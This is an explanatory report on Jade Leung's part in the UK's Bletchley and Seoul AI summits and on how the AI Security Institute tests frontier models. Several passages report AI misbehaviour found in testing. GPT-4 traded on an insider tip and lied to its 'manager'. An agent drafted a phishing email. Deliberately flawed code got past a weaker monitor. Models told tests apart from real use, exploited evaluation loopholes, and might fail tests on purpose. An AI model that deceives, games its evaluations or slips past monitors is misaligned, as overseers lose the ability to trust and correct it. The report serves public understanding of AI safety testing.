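# Jade Leung's role in the Bletchley Park and Seoul AI summits

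## The two summits and Leung's recorded part in them

Jade Leung is an AI governance specialist who left OpenAI for the UK government in October 2023. She had earlier helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Her profile page there, GovAI's *Jade Leung*, lists her role as Head of Research and Partnerships. At OpenAI she ran the governance team. Her speaker biography for a trade conference, The AI Summit London's *Jade Leung*, lists her work at the company as safety standards, international cooperation and regulation of the most advanced models. She also holds a doctorate in AI governance and has been a partner at Apollo Projects, an early-stage technology investor.

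Leung's government career began just before the first of two international summits on AI safety, which the UK hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The Republic of Korea and the UK jointly hosted the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leung joined the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had set up earlier in 2023 to assess the risks of the most capable AI models. In November 2023 its work passed to a new AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the job of testing advanced models and researching their risks, and stated that it was not a regulator.

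### Bletchley Park and its Declaration

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was one of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's two representatives in preparing the Bletchley summit. A week after it closed, he told MPs why it had seemed urgent. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he recalled that OpenAI had finished GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times as much investment behind them, and neither governments nor the developers could predict what those models would be able to do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* focused the meeting on two dangers: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over systems that depart from human intentions.

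About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They represented 28 countries, including China, and the European Union. The first day had eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do about them. On the second day, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met ministers from all the countries present, who backed a scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Meanwhile, Sunak chaired a smaller session of allied governments and AI companies. It produced a voluntary plan for governments to test new models before release, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

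The UK government published the summit's best-known product, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), on the first day. The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as narrower systems with similarly harmful capabilities. The definition sets no fixed technical line, so what counts as frontier AI changes as the technology advances.

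The signatories traced the risks of such models to deliberate misuse and to problems of control, where a system does something people did not intend. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation, and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also listed more familiar concerns, including bias, privacy and deceptive content. They did not use the word "existential", but it came up that day at the roundtable on loss of control. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), existing models posed no existential risk, but there was too little evidence to rule one out from future models.

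The Declaration is not binding. Asked about this by the Labour MP Dawn Butler, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it was "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations beyond the public statement itself. Its text does not commit any country to pass a law, or any company to submit a model for testing or hold one back. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each would write its own and that these could differ. They said developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. New Zealand joined on the same terms in October 2024.

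### Leung's arrival and the day-one demonstrations

The first public mention of Leung's part came on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the taskforce, announced her recruitment in its second progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). He described her as the person who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), with a focus on regulation, international governance and safety protocols for coming models. He gave her no job title. In the official report he welcomes her to "our team", but in a version reproduced in the commentary *On the UK Summit* he welcomes her to the "leadership team". This small difference is the best sign that she arrived as a senior figure.

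In the same report, Hogarth wrote that the taskforce's researchers would give 10-minute demonstrations on the summit's first day, covering misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. These subjects correspond to the four roundtables on risk. Clifford later told MPs that each roundtable had opened with a presentation from the team.

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published three months later, gives the fullest published account of the research behind the demonstrations. Some of the content came from the government and some from outside partners. For the session on societal harm, the government team tested career advice. It invented profiles of teenagers, varied their sex and their parents' occupations, and asked a language model to act as a friend and recommend a career. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent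 parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. For one with the same interests but less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. Clifford described this demonstration to the MPs too, partly to answer the complaint that the summit had ignored bias.

The session on loss of control drew on three outside groups. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human help), gave the example of an agent told to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but could not complete the practical steps needed to carry out the scam. Redwood Research contributed an experiment in supervision in which a capable model wrote code with deliberate flaws and a weaker model had to find them, but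 missed them about half the time.

The third example drew the most attention. Apollo Research, a safety organisation separate from Leung's former firm Apollo Projects, had put GPT-4 in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio. The model received messages saying the company was in trouble, and a tip from a "colleague" about a coming merger. Although it had been told that insider trading is illegal, it bought the shares in 70% of runs, and it frequently lied when its "manager" asked about the tip. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the BBC, in *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, that his team had to search for a scenario that produced the behaviour, and that the model was not plotting in any consistent way.

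On misuse, the institute described research from the weeks before the summit but did not specify how much of it the audience saw. With the security firm Trail of Bits, it had broken a cyber attack into separate tasks and asked experts to judge how well language models handled each one. They concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The study had no comparison group of novices working without AI, so it could not measure how much the models helped. A separate exercise tracked models' progress on 101 microbiology questions, where accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

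The institute acknowledged that the purpose had been to show a broad audience the state of the field, not to present robust research. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who gave evidence beside Clifford, told MPs that much of the work had not been peer reviewed.

The BBC attributed the insider-trading demonstration to members of the taskforce but did not name them. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the date as 1 November and describes an audience of leaders from government, civil society and AI companies, but does not name a presenter. It is unclear from these accounts whether Leung presented the demonstration.

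### From Bletchley to Seoul

The second summit came six months after the first, rather than the usual year. Clifford called this "a bit of a coup" because industry observers expected the next generation of models in the summer of 2024, and he wanted governments to have an up-to-date scientific report before then. In a progress report of 5 February 2024, Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, wrote that members of his team had already travelled to Seoul twice that year to talk to the Korean government, but he did not say who went. He named Leung as a "safety protocols pioneer" and one of the recruits who had "already created enormous value", but again gave no title for her and did not explain what the value was.

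On 20 May 2024, the eve of the Seoul summit, AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced that the institute had appointed Leung, "who joined us in October last year", as chief technology officer. The report also listed other news since February. AISI now had more than 30 technical researchers, was about to open an office in San Francisco, and had agreed a partnership with its Canadian counterpart. It had also released Inspect, the software it used to run evaluations, as open source, so that companies, academics and other governments could use it for free to run their own tests. The summit brought together national leaders, ministers and AI companies, 16 of which made voluntary safety promises there. The report said "the team" would attend, but again did not name anyone.

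The institute published its first detailed test results the same day. In a technical post, AISI (2024) described an exercise carried out that April on five publicly available large language models, which it identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Only the tests in cyber security and in chemistry and biology covered all five models. The tests of safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, covered four, and the tests of autonomy covered three.

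The cyber tests used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to solve a problem to find a hidden piece of text. The institute used 83 public puzzles written for high-school students, 12 written for university students, and 10 private ones devised by its own experts. A model had three attempts at each. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school puzzles but made little progress on the university ones. The institute included the private puzzles because the public ones might have been in a model's training data. Scores on the private and public puzzles were similar, which makes it unlikely that the models were relying on memorized answers.

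The institute wrote more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, ranging from textbook biology to the automation of laboratory work, and required written answers instead of multiple choice. It gave questions from the same set to people with doctorates or relevant experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave incomplete answers more often.

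That finding was reported as "PhD-level" knowledge, but it should be read with some caution. The comparison relied on few human experts: two answered the basic biology questions, three answered those in each of chemistry and automation, and eleven divided the advanced biology questions between them. A language model marked the answers. It hardly ever passed an answer that human markers had failed, but it agreed with them only moderately on which answers deserved partial credit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.52 with the human markers, who scored 0.8 with one another. The questions also measured knowledge, not the ability to apply it. The institute was still developing tests of scientific planning and trials of how much a model improves what a person can do.

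In the autonomy tests, models received software tools and a job to finish alone. Short jobs, such as fixing a fault on a computer, would take an expert engineer less than an hour, while long ones could take four to 20 hours. Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the short jobs and none of the long ones. Green completed fewer than 10% of the short jobs. The post first lists Green among the models that tried both kinds but then states that it did not attempt the long ones, so the finding that no model could handle long jobs rests on two models. The models tended to plan well but then fail to check their work.

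All four models remained highly vulnerable to basic attempts to bypass their safeguards, and some gave harmful answers even without such attempts. The institute shared its detailed findings with each developer and cautioned that the tests did not certify any model as safe or unsafe.

### What can be credited to her

Leung can have done very little of the Bletchley diplomacy. The government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September 2023, and by the end of October its officials and ministers had already dealt with more than 30 countries. Leung joined at some point in October, so she had at most a month before the summit. The Prime Minister's representatives in the preparations were Clifford and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford. Leung was not one of the eight roundtable chairs, and the published accounts of the talks do not mention her.

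Leung's earlier research also connects her, more loosely, to the summit. Before entering government she co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which centred its argument for managing severe risks to the public on the term "frontier AI", and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, on testing models for dangerous capabilities. GovAI lists both among her publications. The summit adopted the same vocabulary and much the same remedy. But she was one of many authors, and other people in the field were making similar arguments, so this shows that she belonged to the group whose thinking shaped the agenda, but not that she drafted any of it.

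Leung has a stronger claim to the work published before Seoul. Billy Perrigo, who profiled her for TIME magazine in 2024, reported that her key responsibility was designing and overseeing evaluations of whether models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Much of the April exercise covered those subjects. However, the post is signed "Technical Staff", and by then she shared the research leadership with three research directors, Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal. She can fairly be said to have helped lead the programme that produced the results, but calling them hers would overstate her role.

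Sources disagree about when Leung became chief technology officer. Perrigo wrote in TIME that she left OpenAI in October 2023 "to become chief technology officer" of the institute. But the institute did not yet exist that October, and its own report of May 2024 lists the appointment among events since February. The institute's version is more reliable because it was reporting its own recent decision, and it fits with Hogarth's two earlier announcements, which give her no title. TIME probably treated her move from OpenAI and her later promotion as one event. The report gives no exact day for the appointment, so it is unclear whether Leung was already chief technology officer when the tests ran in April.

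### Later posts

Leung kept that job for more than two years and took on a second. On 15 August 2025 the UK government announced that she would advise Keir Starmer on AI, report directly to him and to the technology secretary, and divide her time between Downing Street and the institute (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). She continued as adviser under his successor, Andy Burnham.

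Both of Leung's full-time roles ended in September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances. It credits her with "a leading role" in establishing the institute and with helping to build its research capability, but does not mention either summit. She became Vice-Chair of the institute, under Hogarth, and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, a different body from the taskforce she joined in 2023. The Cabinet Office said she would also take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

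## What Leung and others say the summits achieved

In November 2024, the institute marked the first anniversary of Bletchley with an essay by its director, Oliver Ilott, and Leung. It is her fullest account of what the summits achieved, but it is an official publication, and nothing in it separates her views from Ilott's.

### The argument of *Our First Year*

Ilott and Leung began *Our First Year* by complaining about how people argue over AI. If the worry is that models might help with cyber attacks, resist human control or manipulate populations, they wrote, "then let's measure that risk". Bletchley's contribution to measuring it was the institute, which Sunak launched at the summit. In its first year the institute evaluated 16 models, and they wrote that the results gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". They called evaluation a new science, and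 wanted to test for more threats and work with more companies.

Ilott and Leung argued that no country can manage the risk alone because people everywhere use a model once a company releases it. They therefore wanted governments to have "a developed reflex for responding" if the measurements look bad, which means agreeing in advance which harms matter and how to detect them.

Ilott and Leung said governments would start from a common scientific baseline because of Bengio's report, for which the institute provides the secretariat. An interim edition had appeared, and the final one was due before the third summit, in Paris in February 2025.

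Governments would then decide which capabilities they do not want models to have. Ilott and Leung placed this step at the Seoul summit, where 28 "international partners" agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without suitable protections. The agreed text specifically mentioned help with chemical and biological weapons and the potential to evade human oversight. It did not set specific thresholds, which the institute was still working on with companies, academics and other governments.

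The remaining question was how to track models as they improve, and what to do when one approaches or crosses a line. Ilott and Leung pointed to a network of ten national institutes that was about to meet for the first time, joint tests with the United States, and the promises 16 companies made at Seoul. This was the least finished part of the plan. They wrote of building "institutional muscle", but did not describe anything a government would do if a model crossed a line.

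The argument's strength is that it puts shared evidence before rules. Governments cannot set a sensible limit on something they cannot measure, and they will struggle to act together on evidence they do not share. On this view, the Bletchley Declaration's lack of binding force is not a serious objection, because the declaration was meant to make later agreements possible. Ilott and Leung also welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing as "a critical step" towards the power and independence it needed. Eighteen months later, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute still had no regulatory power.

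### What Leung has said on her own

Leung's individual remarks are brief and mostly about the institute. She told Perrigo, for TIME's 2024 profile, that decisions about governing AI should belong to "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people", outside the companies that build it. Sunak had made a similar point at Bletchley, saying companies should not "mark their own homework", according to the UK government's record at the time. Leung's principle goes further than the institute's powers. The institute can test a model and report its findings to ministers and the developer, but the company decides whether to release the model. She made a narrower claim for the institute itself, saying it was the best single place for a developer to have a model evaluated across a range of serious risks.

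In December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Leung said the institute's job was to "cut through speculation with rigorous science". The results are good evidence for the measurement step. Models' success rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025 on apprentice-level cyber tasks, and from below 5% to more than 40% on hour-long software tasks. However, the government cautioned that these controlled tests did not assess real-world risk and that the report was not meant to recommend policy. Ministers had much better data than in 2023, but they still had no agreed rule for acting on it.

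Leung sounded more worried in May 2026, when she told The New York Times that she was kept up at night by the speed of the technology relative to "the institutions like governments that have to respond". She was not discussing the summits, but the remark is relevant to the 2024 argument, which depends on governments agreeing on limits before models reach them.

### Is there a shared scientific baseline?

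The baseline is the easiest step to check because the governments at Bletchley commissioned a specific report and Bengio's team has delivered it. The team published an interim edition just before the Seoul summit, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In a Commons statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*, a minister said the interim edition was meant to give policymakers around the world a single source of information. Its advisory panel had members from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations.

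The report gives governments a common reference work, but none of them has formally accepted its findings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including a panel of government nominees. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. They make no policy recommendations, and they include a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

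The list of countries that nominated panel members also omits the United States, though it includes China. Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, counted both among the countries on the panel for the 2025 edition (Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*). The published list may not be complete, but if it is, the government with the most leading AI companies in its territory has dropped out. American companies are still involved, with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all among the 2026 reviewers.

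Two of the 2026 findings also create problems for the rest of Ilott and Leung's plan. Bengio and colleagues reported that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. They also wrote that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months later, The New York Times reported that the institute had found models able to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because completing a task is easier than completing it reliably, but it will be hard to keep up with AI progress in a yearly report.

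The baseline has had at least one visible effect on policy. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, cited the first full edition when he told MPs that dangers might come both from people misusing the models and from "the models themselves". He gave this as a reason for the institute to study future risks as well as present ones.

### Outside defenders

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley and defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He based his defence on a comparison with the internet, whose designers never held such a conversation about security and left everyone else to live with the cyber attacks. He argued that the realistic alternative to Bletchley was no summit at all. He thought the word "summit" had raised false hopes of a binding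 text, when the event was closer to a conference. In his view, it was valuable because it included China and started a process with regular deadlines, which push governments and large companies to act.

Martin also saw that people at Bletchley disagreed about what the danger was, a problem that Ilott and Leung's argument does not solve. Some feared human extinction, others were broadly optimistic, and a middle group, including Martin, saw a set of separate and manageable security problems. He recalled that governments had once put too much effort into preventing a "Cyber 9/11" and too little into fixing the software flaws behind everyday theft and disruption. Measurement does little to resolve the disagreement, because someone must first choose which risks to measure, and that choice determines where the money and staff go.

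In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, listed what Sunak had achieved at the event: an agreement on testing, the AI Safety Institute, an international advisory panel, Bengio's report and a series of future summits. Two weeks earlier, he wrote, this would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". But he called the aims narrow and suspected that British influence had already peaked, because the United States and Europe might soon turn voluntary arrangements into regulation.

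The testing agreement was the vaguest item on that list. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised the UK "early or priority access" in June. Sunak did not explain what the new agreement added, or whether governments would receive the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or could only send the models questions.

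### "Agreeing that AI is risky is no progress"

Several academics thought the summit had failed to achieve what mattered. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, said in the university's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, "Agreeing that AI is risky is no progress." She would call the summit a success if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement, and advised the UK to start by regulating AI at home. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the results closer to "a step in the wrong direction". He argued that researchers had spent a decade developing remedies for the harms of existing systems, and that the focus on frontier AI gave governments an excuse not to use them.

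Mercedes Bunz, a professor of digital culture, said in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the Declaration gives companies no framework to follow. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative praised the summit's concrete results but told the University of Oxford that governments had not agreed on a path to international standards and oversight.

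Three years on, there is still no binding agreement of the kind Véliz wanted, so by her test the summits have not succeeded. She considered President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week as the Bletchley summit, much more successful, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The institute and the scientific report have outlasted two British prime ministers. The British argument over legislation continues, and in October 2026 *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

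### Workers and present harms

Other critics objected to the guest list. Juan Grigera, who teaches international development at King's College London, called Bletchley a missed opportunity because the workers and communities most affected by AI had no place at a "closed-door" event. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, found most of the important decisions opaque. She asked Perrigo why a supposedly global conversation had drawn its civil society guests mainly from Britain and the United States. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told him that industry had completely captured the discussion, though she welcomed the late addition of nearer-term risks to the agenda.

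Lulu Shi, an education researcher at the University of Oxford, thought that talk of human extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming, such as marginalised groups under surveillance. The Seoul organisers added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda, but critics then complained that the extra topics diluted the focus on safety. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says this criticism has some merit.

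In their essay, Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute concentrated on "the gravest of risks" because those are a particular responsibility of governments, and that its tests also covered effects on society. This defends the choice of subject but does not answer Grigera and Marda's complaint about who gets to choose. Leung's ideal of a body that represents people also depends on that body being accountable to someone. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a meeting it had requested in July, for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce, was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

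### From safety to security

The most recent criticism comes from Rachovitsa, who gives the UK generous credit for the summits, the scientific report and the idea of a national safety institute, but argues that it then changed the institute's purpose. She dates the change to early 2025, when Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement and the UK renamed its institute. She also noticed that "societal resilience" had replaced "societal impacts" in the institute's public materials, and that references to unequal outcomes had disappeared. In her view, the institute now deals only with security risks.

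The government accepts part of this. In his letter to MPs about the new name, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department would handle. That is a retreat from Bletchley, where the taskforce demonstrated bias in a model's career advice.

But "only security" is too strong. According to a minister's written answer in 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the institute still studies whether models could evade human control. It also supports a fund of up to £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Rachovitsa herself places such problems of unintended behaviour under safety. The institute has also continued to study how chatbots influence people's political opinions.

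The effect on international cooperation is harder to judge. Rachovitsa reported that the United States had skipped two of the network's joint tests, and that members had rejected a British and American proposal to remove "safety" from its name. But in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, the head of South Korea's institute told Yoo (2025) that collaboration remained strong. The network had dropped the word anyway by July 2026, when the AI Security Institute reported on a meeting in Seoul of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institute still evaluates models jointly with its American counterpart, so the practical cooperation that Ilott and Leung described has continued despite the new name.

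### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about priorities, so evidence of what happened after the summits can't settle it. Showing that the institute tests well for biological weapons will not change the mind of someone who thinks bias matters more. But Leung's case also depends on two things that can be checked. One is whether companies keep giving governments voluntary access to their models when doing so is against their interests, for example when a test might delay a launch or expose an embarrassing fault. The other is whether the promises made at Seoul change what companies do, or only what they publish.

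## Whether voluntary testing before release has worked

The institute's access to unreleased models goes back to a promise companies made before Leung joined the government. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. A few weeks later he announced that the three companies would give the UK "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*).

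At that point nobody had settled what "access" meant. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials had negotiated the wording but not the technical details. They first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because other governments would then want the same and because they had spent millions protecting their models from theft. Officials soon realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

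Government officials worried that a company could watch the tests on its own servers and adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves.

### What Bletchley added

On 2 November 2023 ten countries, the European Union and ten companies backed a statement on safety testing. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration the day before, did not back the statement.

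The text the UK government published is cautiously worded. Participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. They agreed that it was critical to assess the risks of new models before and after deployment. No company promised to hand over a particular model.

British officials described a firmer agreement. Sunak called it a "historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, and the government wrote in its summary of the summit that participants had "agreed to state-led testing" before release. Three months later, Hogarth wrote that companies had agreed that governments should test their models before release. By May 2024 the AI Security Institute was using milder wording, that companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations",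 which is closer to the original. Whether a company broke its word by releasing an untested model therefore depends on which account is used.

The statement set no minimum time between a government receiving a model and the company releasing it, and did not specify whether testers would see anything beyond the model's answers. It did not require a company to delay a launch or fix a fault after a bad test result.

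The text also gave governments a role in making sure outside evaluations happen for models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies are American, so read literally, it gave the US government the main responsibility for testing their models. Other governments kept the right to protect their own citizens, and governments planned to share results where they could do so safely. But Britain was not guaranteed a turn to test the models, which became important in 2026.

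### How the institute tests a model

As chief technology officer, Leung oversaw a programme that combined several kinds of test. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes them most fully. The cheapest tests are automated. The institute puts hundreds of questions to a model, and a second model marks the answers against criteria written by experts. In a more demanding version, the model receives software tools and must complete a multi-step task, like the hidden-text puzzles in the April 2024 exercise. Automated tests check many things quickly but do not resemble ordinary use, and the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

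Expert red-teaming is slower. Specialists try to draw out harmful behaviour from a model, sometimes by working through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, and sometimes by starting from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and seeing how far the model gets. This gives a more detailed picture, but the testers usually try each scenario only once.

Uplift studies measure how much a model improves what a person can do. They need a comparison group, which the cyber research done before Bletchley lacked. In a hypothetical study, the institute gives 200 novices a harmless planning exercise that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Half can use only a search engine, and the other half can also use the model. If 20 people in the first group and 35 in the second succeed, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

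Some of that difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the invented result runs from about 3 to 27 points, so the model probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −12 to 42 points, and there would be no clear evidence that the model helped. Good uplift studies therefore need many participants, which makes them hard to complete before a launch.

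The institute aims to test in tiers, an ideal it says it is still working towards. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they show something worrying, the institute moves on to manual testing for another week or two. For a large jump in capability, it adds full red-teaming and sometimes an uplift study, which can take several weeks. If a company hands over a model only a few days before launch, the institute has time only for the automated tests.

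Ilott and Leung wrote that the results are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but a poor score does not show that the capability is absent. The testers may not have found the best way to use the model, and someone with more time or better software might get it to do more. The institute also says a model could be manipulated to fail particular tests, which would hide what it can do.

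### The doubts of 2024

The first public complaints came from the companies. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) cites a Financial Times report from February 2024 that developers wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. People close to the companies stressed that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product. A government spokesperson replied that officials would expect developers to deal with any risks before a launch. Developers faced no penalty if they didn't. Three months after Bletchley, the two sides were still discussing questions that the statement had left open.

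Politico then reported that most of the leading developers had not given access. According to a summary in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before deployment, and only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude 3, which the centre described as the most powerful language model then publicly available.

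This and Hogarth's announcement in February that testing before release had begun can both be true, because testing had started with very few companies. TIME later reported that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch and, according to two people with knowledge of the test, had found no significant new risks. The criticism is fairest for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both made the June 2023 promise, whereas Meta had joined only the looser Bletchley statement.

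The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, published the most thorough critique, *Safety first?* (2024), just before the Seoul summit. It drew on interviews with dozens of people who work on evaluation. The institute argued that developers can game tests by training a model on the questions or choosing tests that suit it. It also warned that small changes can make a model behave unpredictably, and that a government might test one version while the public uses another. Because safety depends on how people use a product, the institute argued, a laboratory test of a model reveals little about an app built on it.

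The second objection is a reason to test more often, and the institute does test models after release as well as before. The third is harder to answer, because the institute was set up to study severe risks from the models themselves, and a good result on a biology test is no evidence that a medical chatbot gives sound advice. This limits what the tests can show, but it is not a reason to stop running them.

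The Ada Lovelace Institute's broader complaint was that the AI institute could not demand a model, see its training data or block its release. In medicine, a regulator can keep a drug off the market until it has seen the evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that testing was meaningful only with legal powers of approval. That conclusion goes too far if testing persuades companies to fix faults voluntarily, but in early 2024 there was little public evidence that it did.

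### The access record improves

The record had improved by the autumn. In his 2024 profile of Leung, Perrigo reported that the institute had completed two tests before release, one of them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By January 2025, TIME had named at least three models tested before release: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Ultra and OpenAI's o1. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the tests of their models in launch documents.

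These three are among the 16 models that Ilott and Leung reported for the first year. That total also includes models that were already public, so it is a poor measure of whether companies kept their promise. The institute had also held several joint exercises with its American counterpart under an agreement signed in April 2024. That August, the American body signed its own access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

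TIME's main reservation was that the institute had not yet shown that its tests made models safer. The institute often withheld the results and did not say whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property, so outsiders could often tell only that a test had taken place.

The best evidence that voluntary testing has worked came with GPT-5 in 2025. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the institute's testers discovered over a dozen weaknesses that people could have exploited to make biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model. In October that year, Anthropic and OpenAI reported working with the British and American bodies to strengthen their safeguards. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, noted that the institute had also highlighted developers giving it "deep system access",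 which suggests more than the chat interface of 2023.

However, The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute still finds major gaps in every leading model it tests. Its staff recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours. They pass such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. The institute receives no information about how developers train their top models, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about training data still applies.

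### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. The New York Times reported that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

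Around the same time, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed the institute's 32-step network attack. This was useful evidence for a government deciding how urgently to protect its own systems, and Britain would have struggled to get it without the relationships built since 2023.

Mythos was a fairly easy test of the voluntary pledge, though. Anthropic had already decided to hold the model back, so the institute's work could not delay a public launch. Findings about the model's dangers also supported the company's explanation for keeping it private. The GPT-5 case is better evidence because OpenAI was preparing a commercial release and had faults to fix first, but CEPA does not report that OpenAI postponed anything.

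### Seventeen days in 2026

The hardest test of voluntary testing came from the US government. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

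Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it made available only to a group of American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to widen access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

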